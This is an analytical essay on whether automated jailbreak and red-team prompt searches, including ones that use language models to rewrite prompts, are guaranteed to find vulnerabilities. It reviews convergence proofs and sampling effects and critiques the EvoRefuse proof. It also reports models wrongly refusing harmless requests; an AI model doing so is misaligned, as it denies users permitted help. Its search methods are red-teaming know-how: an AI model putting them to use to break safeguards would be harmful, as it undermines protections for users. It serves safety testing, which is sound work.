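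The first condition is harder to satisfy, because the same d must hold for every population outside A. Rudolph warns that it isn't always enough to check that mutation can reach everything and that selection is elitist. Suppose mutation adds a normally distributed random step to a list of numbers. It can reach any region from any point, but the probability of reaching a region approaches zero as the distance to it grows, so no positive minimum holds everywhere. Rudolph restores a minimum by assuming that all solutions at least as good as any given one lie in a bounded region, which an elitist search cannot leave. If the algorithm uses recombination, the best individual must also have some fixed chance of passing through recombination unchanged.

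A penalty on length can do the same for prompts. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the tester subtracts 0.001 for each token. Prompts of more than 1,000 tokens then have a negative total. If an elitist search keeps one string at a time and starts from a total of zero or more, it may test these longer prompts but never adopts one as a parent. This leaves finitely many possible parents. If mutation can turn each of them into a given prompt in one step, the smallest probability of doing so is a valid d for that prompt.

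### Infinitely many vulnerabilities

The theorem's d can differ between vulnerabilities. If there are finitely many vulnerabilities, the smallest d works for all of them. If there are infinitely many and no two share a prompt, no single d works for all of them.

If the search tests 20 new prompts per generation, then from any given population, the probabilities of hitting each vulnerability in the next generation add up to at most 20. This is because their sum can't exceed the average number of new prompts that hit a vulnerability, which is at most 20. At most 2,000 vulnerabilities can therefore have a probability of 0.01 or more, and at most 2 million can have a probability of 0.00001 or more. Whatever positive d the tester chooses, all but finitely many vulnerabilities have a probability below d.

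Each vulnerability can still have its own d if the search sometimes restarts from a random string of random length. Suppose that, at each step, it restarts with probability 1/10. It then chooses a length, with probability 1/2 for one token, 1/4 for two, 1/8 for three and so on, and fills the positions with random tokens. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the restarts alone give these values for one particular prompt:

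| Length of the prompt | Chance per step, d | Upper limit on the average wait, 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5 × 10^−7 | 2 million steps |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 × 10^−12 | 400 billion steps |
| 5 tokens | 3 × 10^−28 | 3 × 10^27 steps |
| 20 tokens | 10^−107 | 10^107 steps |

Every finite prompt has a positive d, so the search finds any given prompt with probability one and in finite average time, regardless of how the score affects the search between restarts. But these average times have no upper limit across prompts. In the first billion steps the search restarts about 100 million times, and in nine runs out of ten none of those restarts produces a string longer than 30 tokens.

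The tester could choose long strings more often. For example, if the probability of length n is 1/(n(n + 1)), 20-token strings come up about once in 420 restarts instead of once in a million. This hardly helps to find a particular 20-token prompt, because the probability of choosing the right 20 tokens is still 10^−100.

Whether there are infinitely many vulnerabilities depends on what counts as one. Suppose prompts can be any length and a jailbreak still works after any amount of harmless padding. That jailbreak adds infinitely many vulnerabilities if each prompt counts separately, but only one if all its padded versions are counted together.

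### Within reach but never found

Without restarts, an irreducible mutation kernel is not enough for a guarantee in an infinite space, even if selection rejects nothing. Consider a search that holds one string. At each step, it appends a random token with probability p and otherwise deletes the last token. Deleting from an empty string changes nothing. All strings have the same score, and the search accepts every change. The kernel is irreducible because mutation can turn any string into any other by deleting every token and then appending the right ones.

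These strings form a tree whose root is the empty string, and each string branches into all the strings one token longer. Appending a token moves the search away from the root, and deleting one moves it back. In *A Central Limit Theorem for biased random walks on Galton-Watson trees*, Peres and Zeitouni (2006) list three possible behaviours of such walks, which they credit to Russell Lyons. The value of p determines which one applies here.

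The word puzzle gives an idea of the numbers. The tokens are now the 26 letters, and the search starts from the empty string and looks for BREAD:

| Probability of appending, p | Does the search find BREAD? | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | With probability one | About 1.2 billion steps |
| 1/2 | With probability one | Infinite |
| 2/3 | With a probability of about 1 in 6 million | Infinite |

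With p = 1/3, deletions outnumber additions, so the search keeps returning to the empty string, and each return gives it another chance to spell BREAD. *Cut-off and Escape Behaviors for Birth and Death Chains on Trees* (2010) has exact formulas for the average waits in this kind of walk, and the figure of 1.2 billion follows from them. The paper also shows that the average time to return to a string grows exponentially with the string's length. For a particular prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the average wait from the empty string is about 3 × 10^106 steps.

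With p = 1/2, the search still returns to the empty string infinitely often, so it finds BREAD with probability one, but the string sometimes grows very long first. If the first letter is wrong, the search must delete it before it can spell BREAD. About one such letter in 1,250 stays for more than a million steps, and about one in 12,500 stays for more than a hundred million. Because waits a hundred times as long are only ten times as rare, the average wait is infinite.

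With p = 2/3, strings tend to grow, and each added letter has a 50% chance of never being deleted. On average, the search tries only about two different five-letter strings before it moves permanently to longer ones, so if BREAD isn't among them, the search will never find it.

Probability theorists call the walk positive recurrent for p below 1/2, null recurrent at 1/2 and transient above 1/2. *A phase transition for the biased tree-builder random walk* (2024) distinguishes the two recurrent cases by their average return time, which is finite in a positive recurrent walk and infinite in a null recurrent one.

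The search satisfies all three conditions of Rudolph's visiting theorem (A1, A2 and A3). No recombination disturbs a parent, every step on a path of mutations has a fixed minimum probability, and every mutant survives. But there is no k*, a number of steps that is enough to reach the target from any string. Such a number always exists for bit strings of a fixed length. It doesn't exist here because a string of a million letters is roughly a million steps or more from BREAD, and there are always longer strings.

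Random restarts solve the problem for every value of p. If the search restarts at one step in ten from a string of random letters, with the same distribution of lengths as before, it needs an average of at most 3.8 billion steps to find BREAD, even when p = 2/3. A tester whose mutations tend to lengthen prompts therefore has good reason to add restarts or limit the length.

### What a context window restores

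Real models do limit the length of their input to a context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite vocabulary and a finite window make it possible in principle to list every input. With T tokens in the vocabulary and K positions in the window, there are about T^K inputs. The theorems for finite spaces then apply again, and a search that is guaranteed to find each vulnerability will also find all of them in finite time.

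This finite time can be extremely long. Suppose the append-and-delete search can't grow a string beyond one million tokens. It then finds every string in finite average time for any p strictly between 0 and 1. But if the string reaches one million tokens and the first is wrong, the search must delete them all to correct it. By the formulas in *Cut-off and Escape Behaviors for Birth and Death Chains on Trees*, this takes an average of 3 million steps with p = 1/3, about a trillion with p = 1/2 and about 6 × 10^301,030 with p = 2/3.

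A window of a million tokens is realistic. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists this limit for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up at most 922,000. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^4,610,000 possible inputs of 922,000 tokens. For GPT-3, from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of combinations of a full input and a next token at about 10^9632.

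Most of these inputs are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests that the number of meaningful inputs is closer to T × b^(K−1), where b is the typical number of tokens that could sensibly come next. If b is 10, the number of 20-token prompts falls from 10^100 to 10^24, but testing them all at a billion per second would still take more than 30 million years. At 922,000 tokens, about 10^922,004 meaningful inputs remain. Searching only meaningful inputs would also miss some known vulnerabilities, since the strings that Lapid and colleagues found were gibberish.

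Windows also grow from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of 200,000 tokens for some of the company's models and one million for others. The larger window allows 10^4,000,000 times as many inputs, so even a search that covered every input that fits in the smaller window would have covered almost none of the inputs the larger one allows.

### Conversations, images and tool outputs

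The tester's prompt is only part of what the model receives. According to Anthropic's documentation, the context window also holds the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages, the model's answers, tool descriptions, and tool results. A vulnerability may depend on any of these, so a search that varies only the latest message explores a small part of the space of possible inputs.

The tester also cannot directly control some contexts. A developer who returns a tool's result to one of Anthropic's reasoning models must include the model's recorded reasoning unchanged, and the interface rejects the request if anyone has altered that reasoning. A context that contains particular reasoning can therefore arise only if the model produces it. The model is thus part of the search's mutation kernel, because its random choices help determine which contexts the search can reach and how often.

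The model's sampling settings then affect the search. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Zekri and colleagues measured how long a toy model with two tokens and a window of three took to settle into a long-run output pattern that no longer depended on the input. It took about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps. A search that relies on the model to reach new contexts may likewise need far longer at a low temperature, even if every context remains possible.

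Images enlarge the space further. Anthropic allows up to 600 in a single request to its models with the largest context windows. There are about 10^7,200,000 possible images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, more than the number of texts that would fill a window of a million tokens. The number of possible requests is still finite, because each request also has a maximum size.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature that lets a conversation continue past the limit of the context window by replacing older messages with a summary written by the model. The number of messages then has no fixed limit, but the model still receives a limited amount of text at a time, so infinitely many possible conversations lead to a finite number of contexts. Two conversations that leave the same context in the window give the same probabilities for the model's next answer, however different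 their earlier messages were.

When the target is an agent, whether a prompt succeeds can also depend on what the agent's tools return, such as a web page, a file or a note saved weeks earlier. Dong and colleagues describe OpenART, which searches over the states of an agent's environment as well as its inputs. They note that persistent memory and interaction between agents have received little attention. If an agent's storage can grow without limit, a description of the system's full state has no maximum length.

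The guarantee therefore depends on what the tester counts as a vulnerability. If it is a context that makes the model fail, there are finitely many, and a search that can reach all of them will eventually find every one. If it is a whole conversation or a history of an agent's environment, there may be infinitely many. A search whose restarts give every finite conversation or history a positive chance of being tried will still find any given vulnerability with probability one, but if there are infinitely many, it will not have found them all at any finite time.

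## Language models as mutation operators

Many current searches use a language model to rewrite prompts instead of replacing tokens at random. The text stays readable, and the changes can take its meaning into account. The model is then part of the mutation kernel, so any guarantee depends on which prompts it can produce and how often it produces them.

The kernel also includes the instruction, the sampling settings, the validity checks and a limited number of repair attempts. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) treats a language-model operator as a probability distribution over candidates, and all of these parts shape that distribution. Before selection, the search rejects any candidate that still fails the checks after repair.

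### Why every token starts with a positive probability

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score s(v), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of v = exp(s(v)/τ) / (sum of exp(s(u)/τ) over all tokens u)

Here τ is the temperature. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. (Computers do round extremely small numbers to zero.) Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use an example with three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

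| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1, least likely token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 70.5% | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| b | 2 | 25.9% | 0.7% | 26.9% |
| c | 0 | 3.5% | 0.00003% | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes c very rare but leaves it possible. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is positive too. A finite context window allows only finitely many inputs, so the smallest probability of that text across all inputs is also positive. A rewriting model that samples directly from softmax therefore has one-step reach, as long as nothing else in the operator discards its output.

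### How truncation creates zeros

The last column of the table shows truncated sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before the model draws one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 both remove c. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), nucleus sampling is the default in deployed conversational systems.

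*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary writing these rules exclude. It checked, for five open models, whether each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles would have survived truncation. On average, 18% of the tokens fell outside the top 10, 8% outside the top 50, and 8% outside a nucleus of 0.9. Rules that keep every token above a fixed minimum probability excluded fewer tokens, but even the best of them excluded about 4%.

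A model can't write a text in a single call if even one of its tokens is excluded. At an exclusion rate of 8%, a 50-token passage contains four excluded tokens on average. The share of passages the model could write also depends on whether exclusions are independent, and Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that they may not be. The model could write only about 1.5% of such passages if exclusions were independent, but as many as 92% if they all fell in the same few passages.

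The loss is much greater when the search space includes meaningless strings. With k = 50, one call can produce at most 50^20 (about 10^34) of the 10^100 possible 20-token strings in the earlier example.

Truncation prevents the model from reaching every prompt in a single rewrite, but a search makes many rewrites, and the tokens that survive truncation depend on the parent prompt and the text generated so far. A word removed in one rewrite may survive in the next. The mutation kernel may therefore still be irreducible, meaning that some series of rewrites can lead from any prompt to any other. The search then needs a selection rule that lets it pass through low-scoring prompts, since greedy selection can reject the intermediate prompts it needs.

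### Refusals and filters

The rewriting model may also refuse to write a prompt that looks harmful. Under plain softmax, other answers remain possible even when a refusal is the most likely one. Truncation can make the refusal certain. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 97%, a nucleus of 0.95 contains only that token, so the model begins to refuse every time it receives the same input. A tester may therefore miss prompts that the rewriting model's safety training stops it from writing, and the target model may be vulnerable to some of them.

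Validity filters directly set the probability of some prompts to zero. *FlashSampling* describes how software bans a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. Other filters discard finished text, such as rewrites that lose the meaning of the original request. A tester may use such a filter deliberately to exclude prompts they don't care about, but any guarantee then covers only the prompts that pass the filter.

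### A convergence proof for language-model optimizers

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management*, applied the Markov chain argument to a search in which a language model makes the variations. Their problems come from wireless networks, such as choosing the power of several transmitters. In each round, the program shows the model a table of earlier solutions with their rewards and asks for new solutions that might do better. In the main version, the next table contains the best solutions among the old table and the new answers. The proof has four steps:

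1. Finite token space. The model writes numbers with a limited number of digits, and a finite set of tokens is enough to write them. There are therefore finitely many possible tables.
2. Markov chain. The model's weights don't change, and each call contains only the current table and fixed instructions. The next table therefore depends only on the present one and on chance.
3. Elitist memory. The program never replaces a table with a worse one. Once a table contains an optimal solution, every later table does too.
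4. Convergence. From every table without an optimal solution, there is a positive probability of moving to one that has it. The probability of still being without one then shrinks toward zero.

The conclusion, Theorem 2, is that the search converges to the optimum with probability one. It corresponds to the best-prompt reading of the guarantee.

In the fourth step, Lee and colleagues derive the positive probability from the fact that tables never get worse, but this doesn't follow. On the trap function, a greedy search that flips one bit at a time never gets worse either, yet it can stay stuck short of the optimum forever. The model avoids this if it can write an optimal solution, or at least reach one through a series of improvements. Softmax gives it this ability, but truncation can remove it.

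Lee and colleagues also consider a version that shows the model only its most recent solutions, and they conclude that it can't guarantee the optimum. That is correct for the table, which may lose an optimal solution, but their algorithm also stores the best solution found so far outside the table. If all transition probabilities are positive in this version, as they state, the search reaches the optimum with probability one and the stored record keeps it. The elitist table may still make the search faster, since the version without it did worse than random guessing in their tests on transmitter power.

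In their measurements with the open model Falcon3-7B, the gap to the solution of a conventional algorithm shrank by about 1.3% per round, so a tenfold reduction took about 175 rounds. Five copies of the model that shared one table needed about 37 rounds, close to the theoretical prediction. But five copies make 185 calls in 37 rounds, so the extra copies saved time but not calls, which matters to anyone with a query budget.

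### The assumption about the vocabulary

To handle truncation, the proof assumes that the truncated vocabulary contains the tokens relevant for writing the table of solutions (Assumption 1). Lee and colleagues argue that a model that understands the instructions will give number tokens high probabilities, so truncation won't remove them.

This is plausible for numbers in general, but the optimum consists of particular numbers. In the power-control tests, each solution is three integers from 0 to 999, and the model's tokenizer can encode each integer as a single token. If the model assigns equal probability to all 1,000 integers, nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes 100 of them, and top-k sampling with k = 50 removes 950. The proof also assumes that the set of remaining tokens is fixed, but in practice it changes with each table and each position.

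These problems are easy to fix for a table of numbers, because the tester knows in advance which tokens can appear and can either turn truncation off or allow exactly those tokens. There are only a billion possible solutions, so the tester could even try them all if evaluation were fast enough.

The tester has no such list for an unknown jailbreak, since finding out which tokens it contains is the purpose of the search. Assumption 1 therefore means assuming that the rewriting model can write whatever makes the target model fail. This is doubtful for some known jailbreaks. A truncated model would be very unlikely to write one of the gibberish strings that Lapid and colleagues evolved, unless the string was already in its input.

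A tester with access to the rewriting model's probabilities could check the assumption on known jailbreaks by measuring how many of their tokens truncation excludes, as Garcés Arias and colleagues did for ordinary text. Finding many excluded tokens would be a clear warning, but finding few would be only mildly reassuring, because the known jailbreaks may be the ones that people and models find easy to write.

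### Mutation that returns to the same forms

Even if a model can write every prompt, it may keep writing the same few. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this with short programs that control an agent in a grid world. They asked a model to mutate a program, then mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, whatever its quality, so that selection could not explain the outcome.

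The main experiment used the model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at a temperature of 1. It combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs of different sizes, giving 150 chains. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical mutation that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. To measure variety, the researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as turning left instead of right.

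Each classical chain visited about 270 programs and 143 structures. The median chain with the language model visited only about 10 structures. In 87% of the model's chains, more than 93% of the mutations produced a structure the chain had already visited. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

The wording of the instruction had a large and unpredictable effect. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 programs and 140 structures over 30 repeated chains, about as many as the classical mutation. Asking for "a small mutation" produced 52 programs but an average of only 1.7 structures. Other instructions with similar meanings also gave very different results.

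The choice of model also mattered. In a smaller test of seven model configurations, Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six different programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on visited up to 301, a new one at every step of the chain. This test had only one chain for each combination of model and instruction, and newer models may behave differently.

The experiment shows that a language model can be a much narrower source of variation than a simple random rule, even in a small programming language with thousands of alternatives available. It is less certain how far this applies to prompts. The closest evidence Gurkan and colleagues cite is a study of repeated paraphrasing, in which texts often ended up alternating between two versions. A search that repeatedly rewrites one prompt with the same instruction could plausibly do the same. But jailbreak searches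 usually keep many prompts and select among them, and some vary the instruction. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would push a model beyond the forms it usually produces. They suggest that practitioners run repeated rewrites without selection to find instructions that keep producing new forms. A red team could do this with harmless prompts before it queries the target model.

### Impossible or only very unlikely

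The experiment can't show that any program is impossible, because a finite record of outputs isn't enough to distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. For example, a structure with a one-in-a-million chance per step would almost always be absent from a chain of 300 steps.

The difference matters for the theorem, because no number of steps makes up for a zero. It matters much less for a tester with a limited budget. Consider two prompts of 20 tokens, and suppose that the rewriting model uses plain softmax. One prompt is readable, and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/10. The other is gibberish, and each of its tokens has a probability of one in a billion:

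| Prompt | Chance per call with the model | Chance per blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 10^−20 | 10^−100 |
| Gibberish | 10^−180 | 10^−100 |

The model is 10^80 times more likely than blind guessing to produce the readable prompt and 10^80 times less likely to produce the gibberish one. Because the probabilities of all prompts add up to 1, a model that gives more probability to likely text must give less to everything else. Turning truncation off would restore the guarantee of eventually finding the gibberish prompt, but the expected wait would be far longer than with blind guessing.

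### When learning from success loses the guarantee

The zero probabilities so far come from fixed settings. Even if every probability is positive at every step, a search can lose its guarantee if its mutation rule changes as it learns. Günter Rudolph proved this for searches over continuous numbers with a counterexample in his 1999 paper *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*.

The search holds one number and adds a random step to it. If the result is better, the search keeps it and increases the typical step size. Otherwise, it keeps the old number and reduces the step size. This rule usually speeds up the search, because small steps help to refine a good solution. But if the search has reached the best point in its neighbourhood, and the only better solutions lie beyond a region of worse ones, each failed attempt to cross that region reduces the typical size of the next step.

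Suppose the better solutions lie between 3 and 5 units to the right of the current one, and the steps follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation starts at 2 and halves after each failure. The chance of reaching them is about 6% on the first attempt, 0.13% on the second and one in a billion on the third. Later attempts add almost nothing, so the search has a 94% probability of never reaching them, however long it runs. With a fixed standard deviation of 2, it would reach them with probability one, after an average of 16 or 17 attempts.

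The problem is that the probability of reaching a given region has no minimum that stays fixed over time. Elitism doesn't fix this, and neither does being able to reach every region at every step. Rudolph shows that the problem persists with several offspring per step and with a mutation that makes long jumps more often. He extends the result to problems with many dimensions in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* (2001).

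The same problem can occur with a language model. Suppose that, of the three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0, only the lowest-scoring one, c, leads to an improvement. If the search starts at a temperature of 1 and halves it after each failure, the chance of drawing c falls from 3.5% to 0.2% and then to 0.0006%. The probability of never drawing it is about 96%. Training the rewriting model on its past successes could have a similar effect if each round sharply reduces the probability of all other rewrites.

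Learning doesn't always have this effect. In the search that Lee and colleagues analyse, the model learns only from the table in its input. Because its weights and temperature stay fixed and there are finitely many tables, the minimum probability stays positive as long as sampling isn't truncated. The probability can fall towards zero when the weights or settings keep changing and nothing sets a lower limit on it.

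Rudolph doesn't conclude that testers should avoid adaptive rules. Such a rule may find a good solution quickly, and independent runs make up for the risk of getting stuck. In the example with the gap, if 50 separate runs each start with the full step size, there is a 96% chance that at least one escapes. Almost all of that chance comes from the first two attempts of each run.

### Adding a random generator

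Rudolph's 2001 paper also proposes a repair: let the adaptive rule do most of the work, but add occasional mutations from a fixed distribution that covers the whole space. The same idea works for a language model. At each step, the search uses the model with probability 1 − e, and otherwise submits a prompt from a random generator that can produce every prompt in the search space. Let L(x, y) be the probability that the model turns prompt x into prompt y, and let G(y) be the probability that the generator produces y. The mixed kernel is

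K(x, y) = (1 − e) × L(x, y) + e × G(y) ≥ e × G(y).

The lower limit doesn't depend on L, so every prompt y still has a chance of at least e × G(y) at every step, even if the model truncates, refuses or learns from its successes. This restores one-step reach, so the search visits any given prompt with probability one under any selection rule. If the search space is finite, it also finds every vulnerability in finite time. For prompts of unlimited length, the generator must also choose the length at random, as in the random restarts described earlier. The generator's prompts must also bypass any filter that would set their probability back to zero.

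The guaranteed rate is very low. If the generator chooses uniformly among N possible prompts, each prompt has a guaranteed chance of e/N per step, which is e times its chance in a purely random search. With e = 0.1, the average wait is at most ten times that of a random search. For one particular prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that upper limit is 10^101 steps.

The language model keeps most of its practical value. It still receives 90% of the steps, so a prompt that it would find on its own in 1,000 steps on average takes at most about 1,111. But a tester with 15,000 queries, the number Munshi and colleagues used, would use about 1,500 on random strings, with a chance of roughly 10^−97 of hitting the particular 20-token prompt. Unless jailbreaks are common among random strings, those queries add almost nothing beyond the formal guarantee.

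Lowering e over time saves queries but weakens the result. If e is 1/k at step k, the guarantee still holds, because these values add up to infinity. But even in a space of only 1,048,576 strings, it takes more than 10^1,300,000 steps to guarantee a 95% chance of having found a given string. If e is 1/k², the guarantee no longer holds, as in the earlier example of chances that shrink too fast.

The generator doesn't have to be uniform. A second language model without truncation would also work, since softmax gives every prompt a positive chance. It would use the e share on text that is more likely to matter, but the guaranteed rate for gibberish would be even lower. No generator improves the guaranteed rate for every prompt at once.

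### Spending a limited budget

*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies how efficient a search can be rather than whether it eventually succeeds. Its framework has three kinds of operator. Generation produces a candidate from scratch, mutation changes one existing candidate, and recombination combines two or more. Each use of an operator uses up part of a total budget n. The aim is to find how high any strategy can make the expected value of its best candidate within that budget.

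In one of their models, each candidate is a number that is also its score. Generation draws this number from a normal distribution, while mutation multiplies the parent's score by a fixed factor and adds random noise. If recombination doesn't help, the growth of the best score depends on that factor. When it is below 1, good candidates tend to lose part of their advantage, and the best score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n, the number of queries. Going from a thousand queries to a million then multiplies the best score by about 1.4. When the factor is 1, the best score grows in proportion to n, and when it is above 1, the growth is exponential. A rewriting model that preserves or improves what already works can therefore be far more efficient than random variation, although no real score can grow without limit.

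Brandenberger and colleagues also prove that a search may need a varied set of stored candidates. In their example, a search must identify a hidden string of n bits. Each generated candidate reveals whether a random selection of positions contains an odd or even number of ones, and recombination combines two such facts into a third. A search that can store w candidates needs w + 2^(n − w) queries, up to a constant factor. For 40 bits, this is about 40 queries if it can store 40 candidates, about 1,000 if it can store 30 and about a million if it can store 20. Recombination yields only facts that already follow from the stored ones, so new information must come from generation. The example is artificial, but it suggests why a rewriting model that keeps returning to a few structures could slow a search even if the population looks large.

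In another constructed problem, a strategy must use generation, mutation and recombination many times each to come close to the best achievable score. Recombination is therefore essential to efficiency in that problem, although it contributes nothing to Rudolph's guarantees.

Reach still matters in this framework. A strategy can obtain a candidate only if one of its operators produces it, so a jailbreak that no operator can produce doesn't count toward the best achievable score. The framework also scores only the single best candidate, so it applies to the best-prompt reading under a budget but not to finding every vulnerability. Under this measure, uniform random generation is worth including only if it raises the expected best score. When jailbreaks are extremely rare among random strings, the most efficient e is likely to be zero, the only value at which the mixed operator has no guarantee.

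## EvoRefuse: a convergence proof for evolutionary prompt search

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake that will "explode with flavour". *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an evolutionary search for such requests. It works like a jailbreak search, except that it looks for wrongful refusals instead of harmful answers. A language model varies the prompts, a classifier scores the target model's answers, and the program keeps the best prompts. The paper also gives a convergence proof, whose assumptions can be compared with what the program does.

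### The loop and the score

A run starts from one prompt, the seed, and repeats these steps:

1. Mutation. GPT-4o rewrites the seed under nine different instructions, each meant to make a harmless request look dangerous.
2. Safety check. GPT-4o also judges whether each rewrite is really harmless, and the program discards the others.
3. Recombination. The program picks two pairs from the four best rewrites, and GPT-4o merges each pair into a new prompt, which must pass the same check.
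4. Choice. The highest-scoring of all these prompts becomes the candidate.
5. Acceptance. A candidate that scores at least as well as the seed replaces it. A worse one replaces it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.

At the end, the program returns the highest-scoring prompt on its list of seeds. To score a prompt, it samples K = 10 answers from the target model and calculates

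score = average over the ten answers of [log c + 0.03 × a],

where c is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the answer is a refusal, and a is the average log-probability that the target gave to the answer's tokens. The second term rewards answers that the target gives with confidence. Neither term can be positive, so the highest conceivable score is zero.

Suppose the classifier assigns a refusal probability of 0.99 to every refusal and 0.01 to every helpful answer. The logarithms are −0.01 and −4.61, so one more refusal among the ten answers raises the score by about 0.46. The confidence term is usually much smaller. The search accepts candidates by simulated annealing, with a temperature that falls from 0.1 to 0.05 over the first ten rounds and then stays there. The search is close to greedy, because a candidate with one refusal fewer than the seed replaces it about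 1% of the time at first and about 0.01% of the time later.

Wu and colleagues ran EvoRefuse from 800 starting prompts and kept 582 results after a final safety filter. Across nine models, these prompts triggered refusals at an average rate 85% higher, in relative terms, than the next-best collection. In a second test, the models had a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests. They refused an average of 57% of the EvoRefuse prompts and 27% of those in the strongest rival collection, with refusals identified by the opening words of the answers.

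The search reached high refusal rates after only five rounds. A single rewrite triggered a refusal 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the instruction. Prompts that trigger refusals were evidently common near the starting points.

### What the proof establishes

The proof, in Appendix A.2, has four parts. Part A defines the quantity to maximise, L(x), as an average over every answer the target might give to prompt x, weighted by each answer's probability. Like the score, L combines logarithms of probabilities, so it cannot exceed zero.

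Part B defines the record as the prompt with the highest L so far. The record's L never falls and can't rise above zero, so it converges by the monotone convergence theorem.

This holds for any search that keeps a record, however bad the search is. For example, if a program tests the same prompt forever and L is −0.7 for that prompt, the record stays at −0.7 and therefore converges to −0.7, even if another prompt would score −0.01. Part B doesn't cover which prompts the search can reach, so it can't show that the limit is the highest possible value.

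Part C concerns J, the true log-probability of a refusal, which exceeds L by at most a fixed amount C. EvoRefuse concludes from this bound that J converges too. That doesn't follow, because J could keep moving up and down within an interval of width C. Convergence does follow from a simpler argument. The number of valid prompts is finite, so a record prompt that is replaced only when L strictly rises can be replaced only finitely many times, and J stays constant after the last replacement.

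J may still settle at a low value. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the main text that raising L improves a lower bound on J but does not always raise J itself.

Part D, headed "Global optimality (almost surely)", adds the missing condition by assuming that mutation can turn any prompt into a chosen best prompt x* in a single step, with probability at least p_min > 0. The appendix omits the final step of the proof, but Rudolph's argument for one-step reach supplies it. If L is computed exactly and the search keeps a record of the best prompt found, it finds the global maximum of L with probability one.

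The condition is an assumption about GPT-4o and the safety filter, and the appendix gives no evidence for it and no estimate of p_min. The appendix's closing list of assumptions also includes a weaker version, in which every valid prompt can appear with positive probability "in finite steps". Reaching a prompt may then take several mutations, and a greedy search can miss it by rejecting a poor prompt along the way. Annealing only partly fixes this, because a poor prompt can become the seed only if nothing better turned up in the same round.

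The appendix concludes that, under the listed assumptions, the search converges and the true refusal likelihood stabilises, which is a weaker claim than the heading of Part D. Parts A to C support this conclusion, with the repair to Part C. Part D supports the best-prompt reading of the guarantee for L. If one-step reach holds for every valid prompt and not only for x*, the search also visits all of them in finite time. The proof does not support a guarantee within a budget.

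### Does the program keep the record that the proof describes?

In the proof, the record covers every prompt that the search has evaluated, while the program's list contains only the seed in place at the end of each round. The two almost always have the same best prompt. A candidate that beats every prompt on the list also beats the current seed, so the program accepts it and adds it to the list. A rejected candidate scored below the current seed, so it could not have set a record.

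The starting prompt is the one exception, because the pseudocode adds a prompt to the list only at the end of a round. If annealing replaces the starting prompt with a worse one in the first round, the starting prompt never enters the list, and the program could return a prompt worse than the one it began with. Adding the starting prompt to the list before the first round would fix this.

The argument also requires each prompt to keep the score it received when the program first tested it. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the program stores scores or measures them again. If it measures them again, a candidate that set a new best score may score worse in the acceptance step and be lost.

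A larger mismatch is that the proof assumes prompts are ranked by the exact value of L, which nobody can observe, while the program ranks them using ten sampled answers.

### Lucky scores

Rudolph's theorems assume each prompt has one fixed value and the search measures it without error. The EvoRefuse proof likewise assumes refusal is a deterministic function of the prompt, which is false for a target model that samples its answers.

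In a jailbreak search, suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every one of them really works 1% of the time. The chance of at least two successes in ten trials is

1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.0043,

so about four of the prompts will appear to work 20% of the time or more. An elitist search that stores scores keeps one of these as its best result. If a later prompt works 15% of the time, it needs at least three successes in ten trials to beat a stored score of two. It has only an 18% chance of doing so, although it is fifteen times as effective.

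If the program that tests one prompt forever draws ten new answers in each test and records the best result, the record can now rise over time. A prompt that works 10% of the time will eventually work ten times in a row, after about ten billion tests on average, and the record will then show a success rate of 100%. The record never falls and it converges, but to 100% instead of the true rate of 10%.

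The EvoRefuse score is also noisy. With the classifier values used earlier, the score of a prompt that the target refuses half the time has a standard deviation of about 0.7. That is at least seven times the annealing temperature, so chance alone can easily determine whether a candidate replaces the seed.

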